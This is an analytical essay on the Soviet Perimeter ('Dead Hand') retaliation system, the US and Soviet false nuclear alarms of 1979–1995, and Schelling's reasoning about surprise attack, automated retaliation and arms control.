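In the early 1990s the Pentagon paid a contractor, BDM, to interview senior people from the Soviet defense establishment. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects the interviews, which were not public until 2009. The table compares what four of the officials said with the three best-known outside and technical accounts.

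| Witness | Was the system in service? | Who or what made the final decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomey Korobushin, former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces | Yes, for use only in a crisis | Sensors for light, radioactivity and pressure, which would trigger the launch of all missiles |
| Vitaly Katayev, Central Committee adviser on strategic arms | Yes, "definitely operational" by the early 1980s | Not completely automatic, since leaders had to switch it on by hand |
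| Andrian Danilevich, General Staff specialist on doctrine | No, the Soviets considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous | People |
| Viktor Surikov, deputy director of a missile research institute | No, engineers designed an automatic version but Marshal Akhromeyev turned it down | People |
| Bruce Blair | Yes | Largely automatic in his 1993 account, "semi-automatic" by 2007 |
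| Valery Yarynich | Yes, from 1985 | Officers in a protected bunker |
| David Hoffman | Yes | Three duty officers, after planners had dismissed a fully automatic version as "absolutely crazy" |

The bottom three rows are weaker evidence than they look because they come close to relying on a single source. Yarynich was Blair's source, as Khodorkovsky notes, and Hoffman also interviewed him at length. Blair first described the system as mostly automatic and later as semi-automatic, which also fits Yarynich's later clarification that people made the final decision.

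The Soviet officials contradict each other more directly. According to Surikov, Akhromeyev rejected the automatic version on Korobushin's advice, yet Korobushin said such a system existed. One of them may have misremembered, or they may have meant different things. One person might call a system fully automatic and another call it manual if leaders switch it on in a crisis and it then runs almost by itself. Katayev's answer fits a system with or without a crew at the final step.

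An internal memo from 1985 is more useful than any of these memories. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee department for military industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which leaders would have activated in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006) published the memo. An official in Belyakov's position would hardly have asked for something the Soviet Union already had. The fully automatic version was therefore probably still a proposal in 1985, though the memo can't show whether it was built later.

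Designers had also studied a version of Perimeter in which, once leaders had activated the system, the command rockets would launch automatically unless someone sent a stop order within a set time. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system*, which draws on Podvig's book about Russian nuclear forces, reports that the planners dropped this idea because they might not be able to stop the process. Wohlstetter had the same worry about bombers that would continue to their targets unless recalled, and he rejected them.

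Podvig's position has shifted, or at least his wording has. Answering readers of his 2006 post, he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". In 2026 he wrote that the system could already work in an automatic mode in the 1980s, although the Belyakov memo shows that the Soviet Union did not operate it that way. The second statement is easier to defend. The rockets, the tests and the date of entry into service are well established, and the equipment could very likely have run without the bunker crew, but nobody has produced a document showing that the Soviet Union ever ran it that way.

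### Why keep a deterrent secret?

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which wasted whatever deterrent value the system had. American intelligence noticed the November 1984 test, but the public learned of the system only in 1993, when Blair described it in the *New York Times*.

No published Soviet document explains why the existing system was kept secret. The Soviet Union normally kept nuclear command secret, and it also had a military reason to do so, since an enemy who knew where the bunkers and command rockets were could attack them first. Belyakov clearly understood that secrecy weakened deterrence, because he wanted to tell the adversary about the automatic version. The simplest explanation may be that the existing system's designers built it more to reassure Soviet leaders than to frighten American ones.

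### Did Perimeter buy time?

Yarynich defended Perimeter by arguing that it removed the need to launch on warning. A leader who received a warning could activate the system and then wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if he died. This benefit depends only on the leader trusting the system, so it holds even if the enemy doesn't know the system exists.

The leaders had reason to want the extra time. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), a Soviet general recalls a 1972 command exercise in which officers asked Leonid Brezhnev to push a button. Brezhnev "trembled" and asked the defense minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

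Khromov's handwritten notes, which Podvig published in 2019, support Yarynich's argument. According to Khromov, leaders would use the minutes between detection and impact to prepare a response, but could order the launch only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig concluded that a false alarm alone, such as the one Stanislav Petrov handled in 1983, would not have led to a launch. He thought the system could probably even take hits from a few accidentally launched missiles without retaliating.

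If Khromov was right, however, the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning, so Perimeter did not replace that policy. Podvig's explanation is that Soviet early warning could not count on two different types of sensor to confirm an attack, as the American system can, and that geography left too little time for a decision. The designers had to assume that warheads would land before the leaders decided. On this account, Perimeter only reduced the risk that waiting would prevent Soviet retaliation.

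Khromov may also have been wrong, or may have described rules that leaders would not have followed strictly. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in the book that Khromov annotated, called a launch-on-warning strike the main option in Soviet doctrine. Podvig later blamed this on terms borrowed from the American debate. The Russian phrase *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, which Western writers usually translate as launch on warning, meant a launch under attack after some warheads had already exploded. But Danilevich told his interviewers that better early warning and faster missiles had made an automatic trigger unnecessary, which makes sense only if the Soviet Union hoped to launch quickly. Podvig says no outsider really knows whether Russia has a launch-on-warning option today.

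Activating the system also carries a risk. Yarynich described how, in the 1970s, the rocket forces' command center sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedures and raised its readiness. The danger ended because people in the other divisions doubted the command and recognized the error.

Perimeter probably made it easier for a Soviet leader to wait, as long as he trusted it and a crew, rather than the sensors, still decided whether to launch the rockets. There is no public record of a leader using it this way in a crisis.

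### American and British answers to the same problem

The United States had command rockets too. From 1963 to 1991 the Air Force kept the Emergency Rocket Communications System ready, first on small rockets in Nebraska and later on Minuteman missiles in Missouri. Like the Soviet rockets, they carried transmitters instead of warheads. An officer would record a launch order, and the rocket would broadcast it to bombers, submarines and missile crews for up to half an hour. The crews had to authenticate the order and carry it out, whereas the Soviet rockets sent their orders directly to the missiles.

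The Air Force also kept a command post, known as Looking Glass, in the air around the clock from February 1961 to July 1990. A general was always on board, ready to take over if an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground. Besides sending messages, the aircraft kept a senior officer alive to judge what had happened, which Perimeter's rockets could not do. The Soviet Union built airborne command posts as well, and Podvig lists them among the reserve posts that could issue a launch order.

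An airborne general also needs the authority to order a strike. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower gave senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach the president, and his successors kept versions of it. These instructions could be cruder than anything in Perimeter. According to declassified notes of a White House meeting in October 1968, the existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing during an attack. President Johnson agreed to change them so that commanders could respond against the country that had attacked, and could respond to a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

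Predelegation and Perimeter are more alike than their reputations suggest, since in both, leaders delegate the decision to use nuclear weapons before a war starts. But the American orders went to senior commanders, while a much more junior Soviet crew would have taken charge if sensors detected an attack and contact with the leadership was lost.

Britain relies on letters that each new prime minister writes to the commanders of its four missile submarines, to be opened only if an attack has wiped out the government. A letter may reportedly tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgment, or to put the submarine under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread. The arrangement is possible because British crews can fire without a code from London.

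The commander has to infer from silence that the government is gone, and one reported test is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. This resembles Perimeter's check on its links to the General Staff. But because the enemy cannot find the submarine, the commander can spend hours or days making sure. An attacker also cannot know the letter's instructions, and even a modest chance that they order retaliation may deter an attack.

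The Soviet Union could have copied only part of this. It had missile submarines, but it kept most of its warheads on land-based missiles, which the enemy could target, so its leaders could not wait days to launch them. Nor did they trust scattered commanders enough to give them launch codes in peacetime.

### Perimeter today

Russia no longer hides Perimeter's existence. According to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*, Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the rocket forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on combat duty. He described it as a way to get orders to launchers that other channels could not reach.

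Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president who is now deputy chairman of the country's Security Council, used Dead Hand as a threat at the end of July 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump over the war in Ukraine. He told Trump to "remember how dangerous the fabled 'Dead Hand' can be", as translated in Dagens' *Inside the secret system designed to launch nukes automatically*. On August 1 Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response to Medvedev's statements. He did not say where they were going, or whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered.

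Neither man changed the nuclear balance. American missile submarines on patrol can already strike Russia, and Medvedev does not command Russia's nuclear forces. Still, the exchange was not reassuring. Moving missile submarines closer to Russia would shorten its warning time and so strengthen the original case for Perimeter.

More substantial news came in September 2026, when Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) reported on an investigation by the Danish outlet, the *Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group founded by Khodorkovsky. The journalists had collected more than two million Russian procurement documents. These showed purchases between 2018 and 2024 for Object 1335, a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals called Kosvinsky Kamen, including over 600 kilometers of electric cable and enough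 steel for three Eiffel Towers. The documents mention at least 24 underground chambers.

Podvig accepted the evidence of building work but rejected the claim that Russia had "reactivated" anything. He concluded that the bunker had never closed from a poster found by the Dossier Center, which gives a chronology of the military unit at the site and dates the start of construction to 1982. He also saw no sign of paranoia, since any nuclear state needs a command system that can survive an attack. Yesina's *Russia has modernized the "Perimeter" retaliatory nuclear strike system* (2026) reports that Lewis read the upgrade as a sign of Russian concern about growing American capabilities. It also quotes a Norwegian military lecturer who mentioned the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran, but those strikes came in 2025, after the purchases. TSN's *Putin's "Dead Hand"* reports that a secret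 decree had already ordered a new control component for Perimeter in 2005, and that the component passed its tests by 2010 and then went to Object 1335.

*Objekt 1335. Rusové obnovili bunkr soudného dne*, on the Czech site iDNES.cz, reports that some experts believe Russia left the tenders public on purpose so that the West would notice. This would fit a strategy of deterrence, and Putin spoke publicly in November 2020 about a command post with "absolute" protection. But Danwatch says that the Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access to the procurement database, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate signal.

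The most important claim about the officers in the bunker comes from Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop Perimeter and later led work on its upgrade. He wrote in a veterans' newspaper that Russia can now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In the automated mode, a person makes the final decision. In the automatic mode, leaders activate the system beforehand and the launch follows once the conditions are met. The Insider cites another officer, Colonel Andreyev, who wrote that the facility went on combat duty in 2023.

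Khalin is well placed to know, but he described what the system can do, not how Russia operates it. Purchases of steel and cable cannot show how Russia operates it either. It is also unclear whether the automatic mode is new, given what Podvig says about the 1980s.

Khodorkovsky considers the difference between the two modes enormous, because a person can hesitate and check the information again. Podvig thinks it matters little whether an officer deep inside a mountain turns a key when a red light comes on or the light's signal goes straight to the circuit. The mistaken preliminary command of the 1970s supports Khodorkovsky's view, since most of the commanders who received it did hesitate. But it was peacetime, and they could see that nothing else was wrong. A crew cut off underground after real explosions would have far less information, and might well turn the key when the light came on.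 Podvig worries more about automation at the start of the process, where computers assess the warning data and tired or frightened people may simply accept the result.

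## How can automated retaliation turn a crisis into a war?

A government may start a war it does not want because it believes the enemy is about to start one. Automated retaliation reduces this danger by giving the enemy less to gain from striking first, but it also increases the danger because a machine might launch by mistake.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

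Two nuclear states in a crisis are in much the same position. The illustrative numbers below show the harm one state expects to suffer. Its rival faces the same harm.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 0 | 100 |
| **State strikes** | 50 | 75 |

Both do best if both wait. Let p be the chance, as the state sees it, that its rival will strike. On average, waiting costs 100p and striking costs 50(1 − p) + 75p. Striking looks better when

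**p > 2/3**

The state loses 50 even if its first strike succeeds, so it would never attack a rival that it trusted to wait. It strikes only to avoid losing 100.

Schelling found that when two calculating players know the basic risks, a small fear on each side does not grow just because each thinks about the other's fear. The danger either stays the same or jumps to certainty. Suppose that states A and B each have a 10 percent chance of attacking for no good reason, and both know it. Ten percent is far below the threshold for striking first in self-protection, so neither has a reason to do so, and each can see that the other has no reason either. If B's chance were 70 percent, A would strike to protect itself, and B would expect this and strike too.

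Fear builds up step by step when people react to it without calculating. The more frightened a burglar looks, the more likely a nervous householder is to fire, which frightens the burglar further. Schelling showed that warning systems can produce the same spiral even if nobody panics. For a given budget, a system that misses fewer attacks usually gives more false alarms. A state that becomes more afraid will accept more false alarms to avoid missing an attack. Its rival then faces a higher chance of a mistaken attack and may adjust its own system in the same way. The two may settle at a higher level of danger, or the danger may keep rising. Schelling calculated that if both states were equally likely to attack deliberately, the best agreement on equal terms would be to have no warning systems.

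This result assumes that every false alarm ends in an attack. Real alarms have mostly led to reversible precautions, such as starting the engines of bombers. The closer a warning system comes to launching weapons by itself, the better Schelling's model describes it.

### How survivable and automatic forces change the choice

The threshold depends on how much a state gains by going first.

| | Vulnerable forces | Survivable forces | Automatic retaliation |
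|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Striking a waiting rival | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Both strike | 75 | 75 | 95 |
| Being struck first | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Striking looks better when p exceeds | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

With survivable forces, the side that strikes first loses more because many of its rival's weapons remain, and the side struck first loses less because it can still fight back. Striking first therefore reduces a side's losses by only 10 instead of 50. Automatic retaliation also reduces this advantage to 10, but by making a first strike almost as disastrous for the attacker as suffering one.

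Automation is slightly better if judged by the threshold alone, but p, the total chance of attack, must now include launches that nobody ordered. If d is the chance of a deliberate attack and f is the chance of a false launch, then p = d + (1 − d)f. Suppose a government puts d at 0.93, below the threshold of 0.95. A 30 percent chance that jamming or damage will set off the rival's machine raises p to 0.951, which is above the threshold, so striking first now looks better.

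Such high estimates would be rare even in a crisis. In the earlier comparison of automated and human retaliation, the total risk with automation was only 0.003, far too low to frighten anyone into striking first. The main danger of a false launch is the attack itself rather than the rival's fear of one. Any war that follows also brings losses of 90 to 100 instead of 70 to 80, which is a milder form of Kahn's objection to the doomsday machine.

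### How much does an alarm prove?

Suppose a sensor detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack. In calm times, the chance of an attack on any day might be 1 in 100,000. Over 100,000 such days, the sensor would give about 100 false alarms and probably detect the one real attack. An alarm therefore has about a 1 percent chance of being real.

In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might be 1 in 100 per day. Over 100,000 days like that, there would be 1,000 attacks. The sensor would detect 990 of them and give 99 false alarms, so an alarm would be real about 91 percent of the time. The equipment is exactly the same. If q is the chance of an attack before the alarm, the chance after it is

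**0.99q / (0.99q + 0.001(1 − q))**

The cost table also applies to a government that has just received an alarm. If the alarm is real, a government that waits suffers a first strike, while launching at once makes the strikes nearly simultaneous. If the alarm is false, waiting does no harm, while launching starts a war with a rival that was waiting. In calm times, the chance that an alarm is real is 1 percent, far below every threshold for launching. In the crisis, it is 91 percent, which is above the threshold for a state with vulnerable missiles but below the threshold for one with well-protected missiles, so the first would launch and the second would wait.

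A machine that launches on every alarm does so regardless of the political situation. Its designers could make it take that situation into account, but someone would then have to enter an estimate of how likely an attack was that day. Nobody can measure that likelihood, and a frightened government would probably set it too high.

A second sensor helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons. If it is as good as the first and independent of it, both will give a false alarm on the same day only about once in a million days. Two alarms in calm times then mean a real attack about 91 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for an alarm when there is only one sensor. If only one of the two sensors gives an alarm, the chance of an attack is about 1 in 10,000 in calm times but still about 9 percent in the crisis, so a government might remain worried even though the other sensor shows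 nothing.

Faults that affect both sensors, such as bad software or enemy deception, destroy most of this gain. If one false alarm in ten came from such a fault, the chance that a double alarm in calm times is real would fall from 91 percent to about 9 percent. If every false alarm came from a shared fault, the chance would fall to about 1 percent, the same as with one sensor.

American warning satellites and radars rely on different physical effects, so the same cloud or meteor is unlikely to fool both. But their data go through computers and communication lines that different command posts share, and the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began in those shared systems.

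### False alarms from 1979 to 1995

Warning centers constantly deal with suspicious signals. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, records 3,703 routine conferences between American command posts from January 1979 to June 1980. Officers held another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to a higher-level conference with more senior officers. Two of these were the false alarms of 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, and the others came from a falling rocket body and a Soviet missile exercise. No alarm had ever led to a conference at the final level, which brings in the president.

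| Alarm | Cause | Duration | Who doubted it, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979 | A simulated attack appeared on live warning displays | 6 to 8 minutes | NORAD, because the satellites showed no missiles |
| United States, 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip changed the number of missiles in routine messages | 33 minutes | Command post staff, because the sensors showed nothing and the numbers made no sense |
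| United States, 6 June 1980 | The same chip | 17 minutes | Command post staff, for the same reasons and because they knew about the fault |
| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | Satellites mistook sunlight on high clouds for missile launches | Several minutes | Stanislav Petrov, because there were only five missiles and radar did not confirm them |
| Russia, 25 January 1995 | A research rocket looked like a submarine-launched missile | Several minutes, during a flight of about 24 | Russian officers, because the rocket was heading away from Russia |

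The 1979 alarm began with a software test at NORAD's underground headquarters. The test simulated a world war and, according to the U.S. Space Force, involved hundreds of artificial launch messages on an off-line backup system. The simulation somehow reached the live displays, which showed 1,400 approaching missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive reports that NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that there was no attack, while the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American nonprofit, says it took six. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly what had gone wrong.

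A chip worth less than 50 cents caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly checked its communication lines by sending other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD staff did not notice, because they had no display showing what their equipment was sending.

Podvig reconstructed the false alarm of 3 June 1980 in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At about 2:25 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, but a few minutes later it showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon's display showed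 200 submarine-launched ones. NORAD had said early on that its sensors had detected nothing. Even so, the Pentagon called in more senior officers at 2:49, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Strategic Air Command ended its alert at 2:58.

The staff gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for their doubts. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The displays all received their information from the same faulty equipment, and the mistake was easy to recognize partly because the chip failed at random. If a fault had sent every command post the same plausible number, the raw sensor data would have been the only remaining reason for doubt.

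On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was running the same equipment to find it. Strategic Air Command again sent crews to their aircraft and stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the other command posts ended their conference.

Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, late one night to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dated the calls to November 1979, whereas Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date is probably right, because that alarm began shortly before 3 a.m. and the displays showed 200 and then 2,020 missiles.

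Petrov faced his alarm at a much worse time. In a 1981 speech, KGB head Yuri Andropov made it the agency's main objective not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018). By September 1983 Andropov led the Soviet Union, and the Soviet military had just shot down a South Korean airliner. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) also mentions the American plan to put new missiles in Europe and an approaching NATO exercise. Soviet leaders would probably have put the chance of an attack far above 1 in 100,000.

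Shortly after midnight on 26 September, satellites reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command center, told his superiors that the alarm was false, partly because he expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, whose faults he knew better than an ordinary duty officer would have. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time improving the system's software, and the Soviet Union had put it into service before it was fully ready. Physics Today notes that the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual.

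Petrov's argument from the small number of missiles would be less reliable against a decapitation strike, which might begin with only a few. It was right in this case, and he was not the only safeguard, since several levels of command above him still had to assess the alarm.

In 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights, and Russian radar operators noticed that it resembled an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the operators. President Boris Yeltsin said afterward that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Because the rocket was real, a second radar would have confirmed the sighting, so comparing sensors would not have exposed the mistake as quickly as it did in 1979. Officers had to track the rocket until they could see where it was going.

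### Do near misses show that the safeguards work?

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had recognized that the alert was false and had taken only precautions they could reverse. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that there might be more false alerts, but that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irretrievable. The Soviet news agency TASS, quoted in The Press (1980), a New Zealand newspaper, claimed that the world had been "on the brink of a nuclear war" for several minutes. Both governments had an obvious interest in their own version.

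The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the outcome could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment, or if relations had been more tense. He also thought that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting that the command system had design flaws. NORAD changed the format of its messages and added a display showing what it was sending, but in 1985 the GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that false warnings had not stopped.

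Podvig argues that having people in the system guarantees very little. The operators could see that the satellites and radars showed no attack, yet they kept following procedures based on a display of random numbers. He sees no good reason for the senior officers' conference on 3 June, which Hart and Goldwater had explained as a way to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig suggests that it might have helped if the operators' checklists had let them report that they did not trust the display.

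None of these alarms led to war, but there have been too few of them to show that the risk was low. If each of the five in the table had carried a one-in-five chance of nuclear war, there would still have been about a 33 percent chance of avoiding war in all five. Nobody seriously thinks the risk was that high, but the record alone cannot rule it out.

The way the alarms ended is better evidence. In each case, somebody had time to check another source of information, and several steps remained before a launch. This suggests safeguards work fairly well in peacetime, but it doesn't show that they would work in a war.

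None of the alarms involved a nuclear explosion, so none would have caused a system like Perimeter to launch. This supports the claim that Perimeter bought time. A system that launches on its own assessment of incoming missiles, as Lowther and McGiffin proposed, would have been much more vulnerable to these errors. But requiring an explosion does not fully prevent a mistaken launch, because the explosion could come from a weapons accident or a third country's bomb.

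### Why an irrevocable response is different

Schelling (1960) argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that accidents cause wars only by leading somebody to decide to attack. A government can therefore prevent an accidental war either by preventing the accident or by making a hasty decision less likely. In a fully automatic system, nobody makes a decision after the accident, so the government can prevent the war only by preventing the accident.

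It takes time to establish that an alarm is false. NORAD needed six to eight minutes in 1979, so a machine set to launch after five would have fired too early. The alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted 33 minutes, which is longer than a Russian land-based missile takes to reach the United States. During that time, bomber crews started their engines and then shut them down. They could stand down because they had not yet taken off to attack, but no one could have recalled a missile after launch.

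The crisis example also shows the value of waiting. Nine of every 100 alarms are false, and a machine that launches at once starts a war in all nine cases. If a second, independent sensor shows nothing, the chance of an attack falls from 91 percent to 9 percent, well below even the threshold for vulnerable forces. A government that could wait for this information would avoid almost all of the mistaken wars, but it would risk losing its weapons or its leaders while it waited.

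Designers could program a machine to wait for the second sensor too. This would make it safer but give up some of the speed that made automation attractive. Waiting would not help if both sensors shared a fault, or if the designers had not imagined the situation. A person might notice that several displays show absurdly different numbers, which a program would catch only if somebody had thought to include that check.

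### Two automated systems facing each other

In 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether an American false alert could lead Soviet officers to raise their own readiness and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed official would not rule it out, and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. *'Skynet' Revisited* (Klare, 2020) described how automation could make such a reaction faster. In its scenario, one country's computers misread a sign of enemy activity and order preparations for retaliation. The other country's computers detect the preparations and order their own, which seems to confirm the original misreading. Klare called this a "flash war", after the sudden stock-market crashes that trading algorithms can cause.

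Suppose states A and B both have such computers, programmed to treat each increase in the rival's readiness as ten times more likely before an attack than at other times. A false alarm puts A's forces on alert. B raises its readiness in response, A does the same, and the cycle continues. If A's computer starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that B will attack, its estimate rises to about 1 percent after B's first step, 9 percent after the second, 50 percent after the third and 91 percent after the fourth. The last estimate is well above the threshold for vulnerable forces, although B has only reacted to A.

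B's steps have a common cause in A's own false alarm, which is another kind of shared fault. The arithmetic is wrong because it assumes that each step is independent evidence. A's designers could program the computer to give less weight to steps that A might have provoked. To do this well, they would need to know how B's system reacts, and Klare expects China, Russia and the United States to keep such details from each other.

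People also mistake a frightened enemy's precautions for preparations to attack, as the history of arms races and war scares shows. But they usually react more slowly, which gives a government time to ask the other side what it is doing, and they may realize that the enemy is frightened. Schelling's calculating players avoid this spiral because each knows the other's basic risk of attacking. Two secret systems that respond to every increase in danger with a higher alert are more like his nervous householder and burglar, each of whom may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

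There is no evidence from a real crisis about how likely a flash war would be. Trading algorithms act directly on the market, whereas no state is known to let computers raise its nuclear alert level and then launch without human approval. Exchanges can also halt trading and cancel trades after a crash.

Two systems that wait for explosions would not go through this spiral, but they could still turn a single mistake into a full war. If A's system fires by accident, B's system detects real explosions and retaliates as designed. A's system then detects the explosions in A and launches whatever is left. With a 0.002 chance of a false launch on each side, the chance of war by this route is almost 0.004, about twice what it would be if only one side had such a system. If people were in charge in B, they might ask whether a small attack was an accident, and A could try to convince them that it was.

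Switching the systems off could also be difficult. Schelling pointed out that when two states are on high alert, neither wants to relax first, because the one that stays on alert is in a good position to attack. He suggested planning in advance for both to relax together. If both governments have turned on automatic systems because they fear decapitation, each will be reluctant to turn its own off while the other's is running. The longer both systems stay on, the more chances there are for a false launch.

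## What interests did the superpowers share?

Two governments that are each afraid to relax first can still agree to relax together, even if they neither like nor trust each other, as long as there is an outcome both want to avoid.

Schelling built a theory of arms control on this idea in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005), an essay first published in 1960 alongside Kahn's essay on the doomsday machine. Both the United States and the Soviet Union would lose a nuclear war. Unless the Soviet Union had already decided to attack, both would therefore gain if war became less likely to start by accident, in a panic, or because one side rushed to strike before the other.

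Schelling and his Harvard colleague Morton Halperin developed the argument in a short book, *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They thought the two governments had major reasons to cooperate over weapons and war plans. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), explained why this claim was bolder than it sounds. Even hardened cold warriors accepted that the governments could bargain over some things, but most people assumed that in weapons and war plans one side's gain was the other's loss. Schelling and Halperin also thought that arms control and a sensible defense policy had much the same aims.

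None of this required trust. Schelling suspected that if the two sides pretended to trust each other, they would find it harder to see what they had in common. He pointed out that ancient despots who hated each other had exchanged hostages and drunk wine from the same glass.

### Why protect an enemy's weapons?

The theory leads to the odd conclusion that a state may be safer if its enemy can certainly retaliate. A government with well-protected missiles can hold fire during an uncertain alarm, and this applies to the enemy's government too. A state that can destroy its enemy's missiles therefore risks being attacked by mistake.

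The same reasoning applies to leaders and command posts. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared losing its own, so better protection for them might have made the United States safer too.

Schelling wanted both sides to build forces that were good at waiting out a crisis and punishing an attacker, but bad at starting a war. This could mean choosing weapons that threaten cities over weapons accurate enough to hit missiles. Threatening cities seems less humane, but it gives neither side a reason to strike first. He compared the result to an exchange of hostages.

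It is often hard to say which weapons meet this standard. A missile submarine is likely to survive an attack, but it can also get close to the enemy's coast and strike without warning. A satellite that warns of an attack may, a year later, help an attacker find targets. Schelling expected experts to disagree about such cases, and thought the reasons for an agreement might be out of date by the time diplomats finished negotiating it.

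He therefore expected much of arms control to be informal. When he wrote, the two sides had stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing anything, and each would probably have started again if the other had. Their patrolling bombers seemed to stay behind certain lines, and neither side jammed the other's military communications. But such restraint works only if the other side understands it. If the United States spent more on missiles that were safer and slower to react, Moscow might notice only that the budget had gone up.

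According to Jervis, early writers on arms control rarely said outright that the United States would be better off if Soviet missiles were hard to destroy, although their argument implied it. He also noted that the theory compares striking first with striking second but leaves out how well a state expects to do if peace continues. In the earlier table, for instance, the loss from peace was zero. If a state with vulnerable forces expected to lose 20 from continued peace, perhaps because its alliance was falling apart, it would strike once the chance of being attacked passed about 0.55 instead of 0.67. With survivable forces the threshold would barely move, from 0.93 to 0.91, so protecting the missiles makes a desperate government less dangerous even though it doesn't address the reasons for its despair.

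### The Geneva conference of 1958

Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva in November and December 1958 to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks. Their attendance suggests that both sides recognized the problem. The Western experts wanted a technical study of the weapons that could be used in such an attack and how inspectors might monitor them. The Soviet delegation tied inspection to political measures in Europe, such as cutting the number of foreign troops and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. The conference ended without an agreement.

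In his *Daedalus* essay, Kahn complained that the Soviets had refused to discuss narrow technical questions, but conceded that the Western position may have been too narrow. He thought it dangerous to wait for a political settlement before dealing with surprise attack.

The Soviet Union also had a military reason to dislike inspection. It was the more secretive side, and an inspector who counts missiles also learns where they are. Kahn described a similar American problem in 1950, when the US bomber force had only 18 bases and normally needed hours to get its aircraft off the ground. A handful of Soviet bombers might have destroyed most of it. An inspection agreement could have shown Stalin how tempting a target the force was, so Kahn thought the United States would have had to rearm a little before it could safely discuss inspection.

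### Five shared interests, and how far each side recognized them

The two governments shared an interest in avoiding false alarms, preventing unauthorized launches, removing the reward for striking first, preserving time to decide, and limiting the cost of the arms race. The evidence that both recognized these interests is much stronger for some than for others.

The case for a shared interest is strongest for false alarms. In April 1958 Arkady Sobolev, the Soviet representative at the UN, told the Security Council that American bombers were taking off whenever radar operators mistook a meteor or a flock of geese for an attack. As Kahn quotes him, he then asked what would happen if Soviet bombers did the same. Soviet radar screens showed false blips too, he said, and the two fleets might meet over the Arctic and each conclude that a real attack was under way. His scenario closely resembles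 Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Sobolev was making propaganda against American bomber flights, but his argument required him to admit that Soviet warning equipment made mistakes.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, raised the danger again at the end of the Cuban missile crisis. An American U-2 spy plane had strayed over Siberia on 27 October 1962. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber, which might have pushed them to "a fateful step". Kennedy replied that he regretted the incident and would take precautions against another. Within a year the two governments set up a direct communications link.

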